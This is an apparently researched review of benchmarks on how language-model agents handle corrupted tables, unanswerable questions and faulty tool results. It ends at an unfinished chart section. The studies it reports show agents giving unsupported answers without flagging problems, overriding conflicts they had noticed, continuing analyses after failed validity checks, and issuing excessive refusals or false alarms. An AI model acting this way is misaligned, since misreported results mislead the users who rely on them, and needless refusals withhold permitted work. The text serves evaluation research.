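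A shortcut that works for one fault can fail for another. Many programs skip blank cells when they calculate an average, which gives the right answer for the missing distance. But if the code also turns "$18.50" into a blank because it isn't a plain number, it excludes a valid ride and returns $3.58.

The benchmark's real taxi question is harder. At the standard size, the table has 171 rides, and the model has to add up seven columns of charges before dividing by the distance. GPT-4.1, working on the clean table without code, calculated ten of the rides, got an average of 6.80, and then guessed 7.13 as its answer.

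### Results with and without code

Gu and colleagues tested nine models. For six of them, the next table shows the percentage of correct answers without code, followed by the percentage with code.

| Model | Clean | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83.0 / 100 | 49.1 / 50.9 | 58.5 / 54.7 | 56.2 / 83.3 | 73.6 / 79.2 | 32.1 / 41.1 |
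| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7 / 84.9 | 50.9 / 73.6 | 56.6 / 54.7 | 47.9 / 64.6 | 56.6 / 73.6 | 42.9 / 44.6 |
| o3-mini | 73.6 / 75.5 | 37.7 / 43.4 | 37.7 / 43.4 | 18.8 / 33.3 | 66.0 / 79.2 | 17.9 / 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.0 / 84.9 | 22.6 / 39.6 | 32.1 / 47.2 | 25.0 / 64.6 | 32.1 / 64.2 | 19.6 / 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.0 / 98.1 | 13.2 / 37.7 | 11.3 / 41.5 | 6.2 / 60.4 | 28.3 / 73.6 | 12.5 / 30.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.9 / 75.5 | 3.8 / 20.8 | 1.9 / 9.4 | 0 / 8.3 | 1.9 / 15.1 | 1.8 / 14.3 |

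Using code, o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, answered every question about the clean tables correctly. Its average accuracy across the five fault types was 61.8%, a fall of 38 points. Gu and colleagues' introduction reports a 59% drop on corrupted tables, but that figure covers only logic faults, on which o4-mini scored 41.1%. Seven of the nine models scored lowest on logic faults when using code.

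Code helps much more with arithmetic than with faults. It raised GPT-4.1's score by 81 points on clean tables but by only 18 on tables with logic faults. For o4-mini, which could already do most of the arithmetic, code added 27 points on tables with outliers and almost nothing on tables with missing data or bad values. Gu and colleagues also compared results with and without code on only the questions that each model had solved on the clean table. Neither method was consistently better at keeping those answers right once the table had faults.

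Small differences in these scores mean little. Each column is based on about 50 questions, so one question is worth about 2 percentage points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.

All these models received a prompt that listed the five fault types, with instructions to correct flawed values where the table allowed it and otherwise discard the row. Few people who upload a spreadsheet would write such a prompt, so the scores may overestimate performance in ordinary use. The prompt also means that the failures can't be explained by the models not knowing they were supposed to check the data.

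### Dropping rows and deriving values

Code helps much more when the right repair is to drop a row than when the model has to work out the correct value from other cells, such as by calculating a missing body mass index from height and weight. The table again gives scores without and with code, and leaves out formatting faults.

| Model | Drop the row | Derive the value |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 49.0 / 67.6 | 47.6 / 44.8 |
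| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1 / 62.4 | 50.5 / 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.5 / 66.7 | 22.9 / 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 25.8 / 37.3 | 31.4 / 35.6 |

This is probably because one standard command can drop every incomplete row in any table, while deriving a value requires understanding how that particular table's columns relate. Gu and colleagues read the models' transcripts and found that code let models apply generic routines without identifying what was wrong.

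*AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a more realistic setting. The benchmark includes 57 data analysis tasks with untidy files. In one, an agent had to clean a table of countries and their numbers of doctors by following written instructions, which implied that some of the missing numbers could be inferred. The agent instead deleted every row with a blank number, which left 394 rows from 122 countries, and its final answer was wrong. Xi and colleagues attribute the error to too little exploration of the data and a misreading of the instructions. The task has no clean version, so it isn't a corruption test.

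Logic faults are hard to notice because each value looks normal by itself. One question from Gu and colleagues asks how many runners finished a long race between midnight and noon. A runner who started at 08:00 and took 25 hours and 31 minutes finished at 09:31 the next morning, but the corrupted table listed 21:31. Working without code, o3-mini used only the listed finish times and missed him, although his start time and duration were in the same row.

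Models can make this kind of check. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also without code, had to average the age gaps between film couples in a table where five of the gaps were false, such as 105 years for the leads in *An American in Paris*. It recalculated the gaps from the actors' birth years, replaced 105 with 19 and got the right average.

Other mistakes have little to do with finding faults:

- **Cleaning good data.** On a clean table of an object's movements, Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated the speeds and then deleted those that a standard statistical rule marked as outliers. None of them was unreasonable, so its average was wrong. A prompt that warns about outliers may encourage this.
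- **Ignoring the code's result.** In a question about nurses, o4-mini's code calculated the right answer, 52,786. The model then redid the sum in its head and submitted 51,738.

A correct answer can also come from fragile code. DeepSeek-V3 solved a question about film profits in which some amounts had the word "dollars" after them. To clean the budget column, it deleted everything except digits and decimal points. This was harmless in that column, but the next one contained "$10,823,267 2013 adjusted dollars". The same command would have joined the year to the amount and produced a budget of 108 billion dollars.

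### The effect of table size

Without code, the models' accuracy fell steadily as tables grew and was close to zero at 16,000 tokens. The number of rows also mattered. With the same number of tokens, models did better on a wide table with few rows than on a narrow one with many. Their transcripts suggest this is because they tend to work through the table row by row, so each extra row adds more writing and another chance of an error.

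When models used code, their accuracy barely changed with table size, since a command that averages 50 rows works equally well on 500. Longer reasoning generally improved scores when models worked without code, but helped less when they used it.

This is good evidence that code solves the problem of length for tables that fit in the prompt. Gu and colleagues put the whole table in the prompt in both setups, so even the agents with code could read every row. Many company databases are far too large for that, and an agent working on one would see a fault only if its code checked for it.

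### What RADAR leaves out

RADAR has no duplicate rows, so a model could do well on it and still count the same sale twice. Each table also has only one type of fault, so a model that handles blanks and mixed units when they appear in separate tables might still fail when a row has both.

The benchmark also accepts only one repair for each fault, so a model that fills in a missing value with a sensible estimate fails if the accepted repair is to drop the row.

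A later review also suggests that some of the faults don't work as intended. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had people inspect 154 of the corrupted tables and mark every error that could affect the answer. The reviewers found no such errors in 13 of the tables (8%).

Prior knowledge is another concern, because the tables cover well-known subjects such as films, basketball and the Olympics. *Cleaning or Recalling?* tested how much this can matter when models repair tables. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 91% of years right for real films. When the researchers replaced the names with invented ones made of English words, it got 18% right, although the candidate values were the same. They found no evidence that the models they tested had memorized the benchmark rows, so the advantage seems to come from general knowledge of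 films.

### Later tests with newer models

All nine models date from early 2025 or before, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues used RADAR to study newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They separated finding the faults from handling them, two steps that the original test combines.

To study the first step, they moved the faulty rows without changing anything else. This is a placebo edit because the questions don't depend on row order. The next table shows how often three models, working without code, found every faulty row that mattered.

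| Model | Faulty rows near the top | Faulty rows near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% |

With code, the differences went the same way but were smaller. A tester who always puts faults near the top of a table would therefore get worse results than one who puts them near the bottom. Without code, spreading the faulty rows out also lowered scores by 8 to 16 points. The measure doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that reported every row as faulty would score 100%.

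For the second step, Zhang and colleagues gave the models three versions of each table: the corrupted original, a copy with every relevant error marked, and a copy that reviewers had repaired. Marking the errors made little difference. With code, the models scored 39.0 to 59.1 points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones.

This suggests that the models have more trouble choosing and carrying out a repair than finding the fault. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because a marker around a number turns it into text, which the code then has to clean up. The prompt for the repaired tables also included an instruction to make no further changes, which would prevent the models from cleaning good data.

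Zhang and colleagues then tried a workflow based on these results. A model inspects five shuffled copies of the table, and the program merges its lists of suspected errors. An agent checks each suspected error, follows written guidance on whether to correct it, drop the row or leave it alone, and then answers the question. Across five models, this workflow scored 3.8 to 18.5 points higher in accuracy on RADAR than an ordinary agent with code. It requires five extra calls to the model per question.

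Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, tested stronger models on a different set of faults. They made 506 corrupted versions of 316 Wikipedia tables, for example by replacing the digit 5 with the letter S, swapping decimal points and commas, or shifting a column down so its values were in the wrong rows. Every fault could be repaired, so the original answer stayed correct and the models were never meant to drop a row. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models received the data as text.

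| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Corrupted, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without code | 81.4 | 60.9 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with code | 84.0 | 65.0 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without code | 88.0 | 72.5 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with code | 87.6 | 78.9 | 84.5 |

Dutta and colleagues ran these tests in May 2026, and both companies have since released newer models. Their abstract reports 68% accuracy on corrupted tables, which matches the average over both models and five ways of supplying the table, including as an image. The best setup without a warning reached 78.9%.

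The warning helped models more when they could run code. It added 9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with code and 3.4 without, and 5.6 points for Opus 4.6 with code and 4.0 without. Code therefore seems to protect best against errors when the model also knows to look for problems. But the best setup with a warning solved only 57.4% of the tables in which a column had shifted down. As with RADAR's logic faults, each value looks normal and only its position is wrong.

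Dutta and colleagues also tested agents that received the file without seeing any of it as text. GPT-5.4 scored about the same (64.6%), and Opus 4.6 dropped from 78.9% to 75.1%. These results are mildly reassuring about tables too large to read, but the tables tested were small enough that an agent could have printed them in full.

Training on corrupted tables can improve a model's accuracy on them even when a relative measure of robustness falls. Dutta and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to inspect and repair tables before answering. Its accuracy rose from 30.4% to 39.1% on corrupted tables and from 32.6% to 55.9% on clean ones. Because accuracy rose more on clean tables, the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy fell from 93% to 70%, which makes the trained model look less robust.

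*Fail Loudly* (2026) takes another approach, presenting an agent that inspects its source data and checks each transformation as it runs. The agent is also called RADAR but is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. Across three data analysis benchmarks, 28.1% of the answers it delivered were silent errors, meaning wrong answers with no sign of trouble, compared with 41.8% for an earlier agent, DS-STAR. The researchers didn't add faults to clean tables, so these errors include ordinary mistakes such as selecting the wrong rows.

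### Faults that pass from one agent to another

In larger systems, one agent may extract a table from a file, a second may analyze it and a third may write up the result. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested what happens when a fault enters such a chain. They used 32 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with attached files that included spreadsheets, documents, images and audio. They ran each task with and without faults, for a total of 614 pairs of runs.

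The experiment adds faults after the system has read the file, so the original spreadsheet stays intact but the agents receive a damaged version of the table extracted from it. This imitates a common error in which file-reading software misplaces a heading or shifts a column. The faults for tables include duplicate rows, which RADAR lacks, as well as swapped columns, wrong labels, changed units and symbols inside numbers.

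A coordinating agent decides which specialist works next, and the specialists share their results through a common memory. Mazhar and colleagues logged each step, such as choosing an agent or calling a tool, and compared the two logs in each pair with this formula:

difference = edits needed to turn one log into the other / length of the longer log

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one step. The difference between two logs ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are completely different. In one task, symbols in a column of numbers made a run grow from three steps to nine. If the original three steps are still there in the same order, the difference is six insertions divided by nine steps, or 0.67. The extra steps included repeated calculations and fact-checking, and the final answer was the same as in the clean run.

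The runs fall into four groups:

| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Different steps | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Nearly the same steps | 4.5% | 15.3% |

Runs that changed course ended with the same answer about half the time (40.3% of all runs, out of 80.2%). Runs whose steps looked normal did so only 23% of the time (4.5% out of 19.8%). Normal-looking steps were therefore a bad sign in this experiment, probably because they often meant that no agent had noticed the fault. A monitoring system that raises an alarm only when agents retry or crash would miss the 15.3% of runs in which the steps looked normal but the answer changed.

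Token use was also a poor guide. Runs that changed course and kept their answer typically used 1.5 times as many tokens as the clean run, while the quiet failures used about the same number. But only 16.3% of the runs that used more than twice the normal number of tokens were correct, compared with 23.8% of those that used less than 1.2 times the normal number.

Mazhar and colleagues call a run "recovered" if it gives the same answer as the clean run. If the clean run was wrong, repeating its mistake counts as a recovery, so the 40.3% recovery rate is not the share of correct answers. Accuracy was low in both the cheap and the expensive runs, so this probably happened fairly often.

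They also repeated the clean runs five times on 20 tasks and found that the steps hardly varied, with an average difference of 0.05. This is good evidence that the faults caused most of the changes in steps. But it doesn't show how often the answers would have changed without the faults, so some of the 15.3% may be ordinary variation between runs.

The rates also depend on the model, and could change with a different arrangement of agents. GPT-5-mini changed course and kept its answer in 48.6% of runs, compared with 35.4% for LLaMA-3.1-70B. The rates cover tables, documents, images and audio together, so they don't measure how much duplicate rows distort a calculated answer. A direct test would add duplicate rows to RADAR's tables and keep the original answers, since the right repair is to remove the copies.

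## Experiments on whether language models report faults or decline to answer

Every question in RADAR has a correct answer, even if the model has to drop a row to reach it. TrustDABench, the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, also has questions with no correct answer, which a model should decline or ask about.

### Seven edits that destroy the answer

Shi and colleagues took their questions from two existing benchmarks, AIDABench-QA (mostly Excel files) and DABench (plain-text tables). One language model chose suitable edits for each question, a second made them and a third checked the result. Ten experts then voted on whether the edited tasks were valid, and a task stayed in the benchmark only if at least 90% of the votes were in favor. About 86% passed, leaving 2,340 tasks, of which 1,205 are unanswerable and 1,135 keep their original answer.

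Seven kinds of edit make a question unanswerable. The next table gives an example of each and shows how one model got it wrong.

| Edit | Example | What one model did |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a column | The total score in a staff evaluation | Gemini averaged four partial scores instead |
| Blank some values | One supplier's transaction amount | Gemini averaged the other 20 amounts without comment |
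| Remove a file | One of two lists of people to compare | Qwen3.6 27B reported that nobody was on both lists |
| Remove data needed for a later step | The number of required checks, used to calculate a completion rate | DeepSeek-V4-Pro divided by the number submitted instead |
| Remove the structure | Ten monthly sheets merged into one, with no month column | GPT-5.5 used the month in which each employee joined |
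| Add a conflicting value | Quantities of 43 and 25 for the same batch of range hoods | Claude Sonnet 5 added them together |
| Give two columns the same name | Two columns called "Total Score" | GPT-5.5 used the first |

Eight models worked on the tasks, using Python and a command line. Another language model graded the responses and gave half marks to those that identified the problem but still answered. The results below are averages over the two sources. The last column covers the edits that preserve the answer.

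| Model | Refusal score, unanswerable tasks | Solved tasks that failed after a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.21% | 13.23% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.92% | 11.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.58% | 9.10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.16% | 13.17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.10% | 10.56% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.50% | 36.99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.98% | 12.04% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6.04% | 16.79% |

Even GPT-5.5 properly refused only about 17% of the unanswerable tasks. It noticed a problem but answered anyway in another 15%, and raised no valid objection in the remaining 68%.

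The type of fault made a bigger difference than the choice of model. Across eight models, the average refusal score was 16.49% when the edit had deleted information and 0.46% when it had created a conflict. This is probably because a missing column tends to stop the code, so the model has to decide what to do next, while code can run normally on conflicting values. In the range-hood example, the correct total was either 1,151 or 1,133, depending on whether the batch contained 43 hoods or 25. Claude Sonnet 5 summed the whole column and reported 1,176, which matches neither total.

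The overall scores therefore depend on the mix of edits. Judging from the published averages, about 30% of the unanswerable tasks contained conflicts, and scores would have been noticeably higher if the benchmark had used only deletions.

Shi and colleagues also examined 3,695 AIDABench-QA responses that contained no valid refusal. In 74.8% of them, the model gave an unsupported answer without indicating a problem. In the rest, it noticed the problem but overrode it, exhausted its analysis, or returned nothing usable.

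A model can find a problem in the data and answer anyway, as GPT-5.5 did with the two "Total Score" columns. It compared the columns and saw that they differed in 399 rows, then chose the first because the software had automatically renamed the second "Total Score.1". Nothing in the file showed which column was the real total. The model reported that 58.48% of staff were high performers, while the other column would have given 69.79%.

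Some of the low scores reflect strict marking. In the supplier example, 20 of the 21 suppliers still had a transaction amount. Many analysts would report the average of those 20 and mention the missing one. That answer is useful to the reader, but it gets only half a point in this test. Gemini scored zero because it didn't mention the missing amount.

### Twelve edits that preserve the answer

The other 1,135 tasks test whether a model still answers when it should. The edits include shuffling the rows, renaming a column with a synonym, converting units, splitting one table into several linked ones and adding irrelevant columns. Shi and colleagues report the conditional failure rate.

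Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest failure rate, failing on 9.10% of the tasks it had previously solved. GPT-5.5, which was the best at refusing, ranked sixth. Shi and colleagues' rates include any failures that would have happened on a second run with the original table.

For every model, the most damaging edit was adding rows that the table labels as something other than real observations, such as totals, samples or simulated records. For example, if monthly sales add up to 1,200 and the table ends with a "Total" row that also contains 1,200, code that sums the whole column returns 2,400. A person can easily see the label, but a model that writes the code after looking at the first few rows could miss it.

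Rearranging data across the sheets of an Excel file was the second most damaging edit for seven of the eight models. Shuffling rows or columns and renaming a header did comparatively little harm. Overall, the hardest group of edits caused failures 2.8 times as often as the simplest group.

### Questions that name the problem

Jia and colleagues seem to have found the opposite with their benchmark, SleuthBench. Six models answered 83.8% of its questions about data quality correctly, and the weakest got 77.6%.

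Jia and colleagues started with 1,000-row tables from six public datasets on subjects such as house prices and bicycle rentals. They planted one pattern in each table, and a separate program checked that the pattern was clear enough to support a unique answer. Eight types of question covered data quality, and nine covered how the columns affect an outcome. Combining these types with suitable datasets gave 70 tasks. Each task had a technical and a business wording, so each model was given 140 questions. The models could run Python code.

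| Model | Data quality | Effects of columns on an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6% | 18.8% |
| All six | 83.8% | 41.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 77.6% on these data-quality questions and 13.58% on the unanswerable tasks in TrustDABench, so the gap between the benchmarks can't be due only to differences in the models tested.

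The most likely explanation is how the two benchmarks word their questions. One SleuthBench question is "Which category label in {FEATURE} appears to encode missing, unknown, or not-reported values?", with a column name in place of {FEATURE}. This reveals that there is a fault, what kind it is and where to look. The range-hood question in TrustDABench only asks for the total number launched, so the model has to find the conflict and mention it unprompted.

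Even the vaguer questions in SleuthBench reveal a lot about the answer. In one business version, the model must decide whether any labels in a particular column need attention. It can answer "No", but the question still directs it to the right column. In another, the model learns that a yes-or-no column already marks some records for review and must identify that column. These hints may be why models did better on data quality with the business wording (86.8%) than with the technical wording (80.7%).

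Jia and colleagues also gave the models precomputed statistics, including missing-value patterns and outlier reports. These raised accuracy on the effects of columns from 41.9% to 68.0%, but on data quality the net gain was only one correct answer out of 456. Once a model knows what to look for, it can apparently calculate most of the relevant statistics itself.

Several other differences make the two benchmarks hard to compare:

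- **Faults.** SleuthBench doesn't delete essential columns or add contradictory records, which are the faults that TrustDABench relies on.
- **Guessing.** Every SleuthBench question has an answer, and a model that has to name one of five labels will be right 20% of the time by chance. Guessing earns nothing on the unanswerable tasks in TrustDABench.
- **Room for warnings.** The instructions in SleuthBench tell the model to return only the answer, with no extra text. A model that followed them would never volunteer a warning about anything else it noticed.

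### How to separate finding a fault from reporting it

A fairer comparison would use the same models, tables and faults, and vary only the question. With the range-hood ledger, a tester could ask:

- **An ordinary question:** "How many range hoods were launched?"
- **An ordinary question with an invitation:** the same question, followed by "Mention any problem in the data that affects the answer."
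- **A direct question:** "Does the ledger give conflicting quantities for the same batch?"

The tester would ask all three questions about a clean table, a table with a placebo edit and a table with the conflict. The clean table is essential for the direct question, because without it a model could get full marks by always answering "yes".

If a model answers the direct question correctly but ignores the conflict when asked for the total, it can find the fault but either doesn't look for it or doesn't report it. The transcripts could show which. If it also fails the direct question, the problem is its ability to find the fault, and inviting it to report problems is unlikely to help much.

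Chen and Arifuzzaman's *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* comes closest to this design. Its benchmark has ten groups of data preparation tasks, on subjects such as river flow and food inspections. The tasks in each group use the same data, but only some of the prompts hint at a hidden problem. In one example of such a problem, a file of companies in the S&P 500 stock index stores all the members for each date in one cell. An agent that expects one company per cell might extract only the first and produce a normal-looking table that tracks a single stock.

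Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reported 57% of the problems that the prompt hadn't mentioned and 76% of those that its tasks required it to report, most of which came with a hint. Reporting also varied greatly by type of problem. The model reported the issue in 18 of 19 runs where units needed converting, but in none of the 18 runs where the documentation described the wrong file format. The problems come from the original datasets, so there is no clean version for comparison.

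An agent that finds a fault may not act on it. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 97 tasks based on industrial quality control, in which some analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For instance, if a measuring gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation in a study, the agent shouldn't analyze its measurements. In 272 decisions, agents calculated the relevant check correctly and should have stopped or changed course. They took the wrong route in 201 of these (74%).

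Peng and colleagues count any forbidden calculation as a wrong route, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts who reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the agents estimated that 47% of the decisions that called for stopping or changing course led to claims or recommendations based on invalid evidence (uncertainty range 31% to 61%). That share is still high, but it suggests that some agents run forbidden calculations and then don't rely on the results.

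### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to warn the model in the prompt. Shi and colleagues report that describing the possible edits improved refusal scores, especially for stronger models, but that the scores remained low.

Chen and Arifuzzaman tried a more structured process with four steps:

1. **Plan.** The model reads the task and writes down its goals, the files it may need and the topics its answer should cover.
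2. **Run.** An ordinary agent does the work with this plan in its instructions. It can depart from the plan if the data contradicts it.
3. **Verify.** The model reviews the answer, and a program checks the format of the files.
4. **Resolve.** If the answer fails, the agent tries again with corrections or flags the task for a human.

They compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without this process in 39 combinations of task and prompt, running each three times. They also tested the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 without it.

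| | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 with the process | Sonnet 4.6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems reported | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average task score | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Share of tasks fully passed | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Tokens per task (millions) | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The increase from 0.74 to 0.90 is much larger than chance would explain, and it occurred for problems with and without hints. Most of the benefit came from planning before the work started, which contributed 0.103 of the 0.181 rise in the average score. The retries contributed only 0.011.

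Another 0.087 came from a change in the software that read the answers. In 15% of its runs without the process, Haiku wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting. The original software rejected these answers, but the new software could read them. Some of the rejected answers may also have contained warnings that were never counted, so the software change could explain part of the improvement in reporting.

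The scorer searched for keywords to identify warnings, which is a consistent but crude method. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, repeated terms from the documentation in its explanation but did not follow them in its code. The process also did not help GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both weaker models. Flash-Lite tended to stop early or stray from the task, and GPT-4o-mini ran out of space for its accumulated output.

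*Fail Loudly* puts the checks in the software that runs the agent's code. If a country column contains only "USA" and "Canada" and the agent tries to select rows for "United States", the software rejects the step and shows the agent the column's values, provided it has the complete list. If it has only a preview, it allows the step, because "United States" might appear further down. If the agent tries to combine two top-five rankings without specifying how the rows match, the software prompts the agent for a rule instead of producing all 25 possible pairs.

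Turning off these checks raised the number of silent errors across 1,054 tasks from 289 to 377. Turning off the step that gathers evidence from the source files raised it to 409, so both seem to reduce silent errors.

The system makes fewer silent errors than the earlier agent DS-STAR, even though it leaves fewer tasks unanswered (24, compared with 84 for DS-STAR). The software warns the agent, which then corrects its work, and the user may never see the warning. The checks are best suited to catching mistakes in the analysis. They probably wouldn't have caught the range-hood error, since summing a column of numbers is a valid operation.

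### Faults in the table and faults in the tools

A tool can also return a wrong result to an agent when the original table is correct. A retry may fix this fault, but rereading a faulty table returns the same wrong values.

*When Tools Silently Lie* tested faults of this kind on 118 small data analysis tasks, using a GPT model in three agent frameworks. In one example, a tool reported that Store A had the highest revenue, $450,000, when the source table listed that revenue for Store B. The model solved 92% to 99% of the tasks when the tools worked, but its success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when a tool returned an altered result.

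Another experiment compared ways of catching the errors, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent solved 89% of the tasks with one attempt and 100% when given an ordinary second attempt that didn't mention possible errors. When the second attempt came with a detailed checklist, it solved 97%. The fault occurred only once per task, so the second attempt could get the correct result without extra instructions.

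The advantage disappears if the fault persists. In a separate test on 24 questions about public tables, the agent answered correctly in all 48 retries when the new evidence was clean and in none of 48 when all the relevant values were still corrupted. Results were almost identical when the agent was asked to review its earlier work instead of starting again, with 47 of 48 correct on clean evidence and none on corrupted evidence. A corrupted source table resembles the case where the values are still corrupted. To detect the fault, the agent needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a related column, a second file or the person who supplied the data.

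In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) compared obvious faults with faults that look like normal results. They tested five agents on ten scenarios for each type of fault.

| Fault in the tool's response | Scenarios passed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 43 |
| Error message | 47 |
| Permission denied | 44 |
| Changed field names | 50 |
| Out-of-date value | 25 |
| Contradictory values | 26 |
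| Answer to a different question | 23 |
| Empty result | 21 |

The agents passed 92% of the scenarios in the first four rows and 47.5% in the last four. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The tool's response included the year, but three of the five agents presented the number as current.

Retrying after timeouts raised the weakest agent, a Llama model, from 3 passes out of 10 to 10 out of 10. With out-of-date values, it passed only 3 or 4 times out of 10, whichever remedy Mazumder and Lia tried. They wrote the scenarios for the last four faults themselves and treat these findings as a hypothesis.

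The agents handled contradictions much better here than in TrustDABench, where the refusal score for conflicts was 0.46%. The tests are too different to compare directly, but part of the reason may be that the contradictions here were easier to see. An agent receives a tool's response as text, whereas the conflicts in TrustDABench are often in tables with hundreds or thousands of rows, which an agent may process without displaying the rows that disagree.

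### False alarms

A model that warns about everything isn't much more useful than one that warns about nothing. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 tables have a serious fault, and a model flags 80% of the faulty tables and 10% of the clean ones. It would raise 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones. Only about 30% of its warnings would be real, and people would probably start to ignore them.

Requiring a specific reason helps a little. TrustDABench requires one for full marks, and *When Tools Silently Lie* gives no credit for a general statement that a result may need verification. But a model could still occasionally be right by listing every common data problem.

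TrustDABench, SleuthBench and Chen and Arifuzzaman's benchmark do not report the false-alarm rate on clean tables. TrustDABench's results give a rough upper limit, because a task counts as a failure if the model wrongly refuses after a harmless edit. GPT-5.5 can't have refused more than 13.23% of those tasks, or Claude Sonnet 5 more than 9.10%. The true rates are probably lower, because wrong answers also count as failures. However, the calculation excludes questions the model had already refused on the clean table, and it misses needless warnings attached to correct answers.

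Peng and colleagues provide better evidence about excessive caution, although the faults they test are failed statistical checks rather than bad cells. They created two versions of the data for the same point in an analysis. The agent should continue with one version and stop or change course with the other. The 13 models, including newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM-5.3, made the right decision 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course.

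The researchers then told the agents that stopping for a good reason would count as completing the task. This had very different effects on different models:

| Agent | Correct when it should stop or change course | Correct when it should continue |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked agent | 23% → 79% | 82% → 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% → 44% | 81% → 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% → 25% | 78% → 83% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21% → 29% | 82% → 83% |

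The percentages make the top-ranked agent's improvement look better than it was, because there were 52 decisions in the first column and 248 in the second. It got about 29 more of the first kind right but about 37 more of the second kind wrong, so it made slightly fewer correct decisions overall. This could still be worthwhile in a factory where acting on bad measurements costs much more than a delay. Claude Fable 5.1 got about 14 more of the first kind right with no measurable loss on the second, so greater caution doesn't always reduce useful work.

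Pairing tasks in this way also makes it harder for a model to score well by responding the same way every time. *AgentAbstain* (2026) used 263 pairs of general agent tasks, where the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. A model that always acts or always holds back fails one task in every pair. The best of 17 models reached a paired accuracy of 59.5%. Gemini 3 Flash was correct in 91.7% of the tasks that called for action but only 43.6% of those that didn't. A similar test for tables would pair each corrupted table with its clean original. It would count unnecessary warnings separately from unnecessary refusals, because a reader can skip a warning but gets no answer from a refusal.

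## Experiments on charts

Charts need their own tests because code can run without an error and still produce a plausible but false chart. Suppose an artist called Nova has 100 million streams on a music service and a rival called Orbit has 90 million. If 15% of Nova's streams are filed under "nova" and the charting software treats the two spellings as different artists, the chart will show Nova with 85 million streams, behind Orbit.

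| Name in the table | Clean (millions) | Corrupted (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nova | 100 | 85 |
| Orbit | 90 | 90 |
| nova | 0 | 15 |

Orbit now appears to be ahead. If the chart shows only the most popular artists, the 15 million streams under "nova" may be too few to appear, so readers see no sign of a problem. The total is still 190 million, so checking it wouldn't reveal the fault either. The ranking flips once more than 10% (1 − 90/100) of Nova's streams are misfiled. If Orbit had 99 million streams, just over 1% would be enough.

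Language models often write working code that draws the wrong data, even when nobody has added a fault. In *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 25 requests for charts of Dutch official statistics. They scored the results with 22 yes-or-no questions about the code, the data and the chart's appearance. OpenAI's o1, the best of the eight, scored 9.0 out of 10 for code but 7.4 for data. Llama 3.1, a small model, scored 8.0 for code and 4.9 for data. When asked to compare the numbers of newborn boys and girls across regions, GPT-4 grouped the births by year instead.

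A newer model, Claude 3.7, scored 9.8 for code and 9.4 for data when it could look at its own charts and revise them. Suleymanli and colleagues didn't report its results without this feedback, so part of the improvement may come from the model itself. Looking at a chart is unlikely to reveal a split name, because a bar of 85 looks as normal as a bar of 100.

A chart can look good and still be wrong. *PlotCraft* (2025) describes a generated chart that looked very good but didn't follow its instructions, for example by drawing a line where the task asked for an area chart. *Vibe Analysis* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people who make charts for a living, 11 of whom described language models making things up. One had seen a model add points that weren't in the data. The interviewees also reported mistakes in loading files, filtering rows and removing duplicates.

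### ChatGPT's charts of corrupted Spotify data

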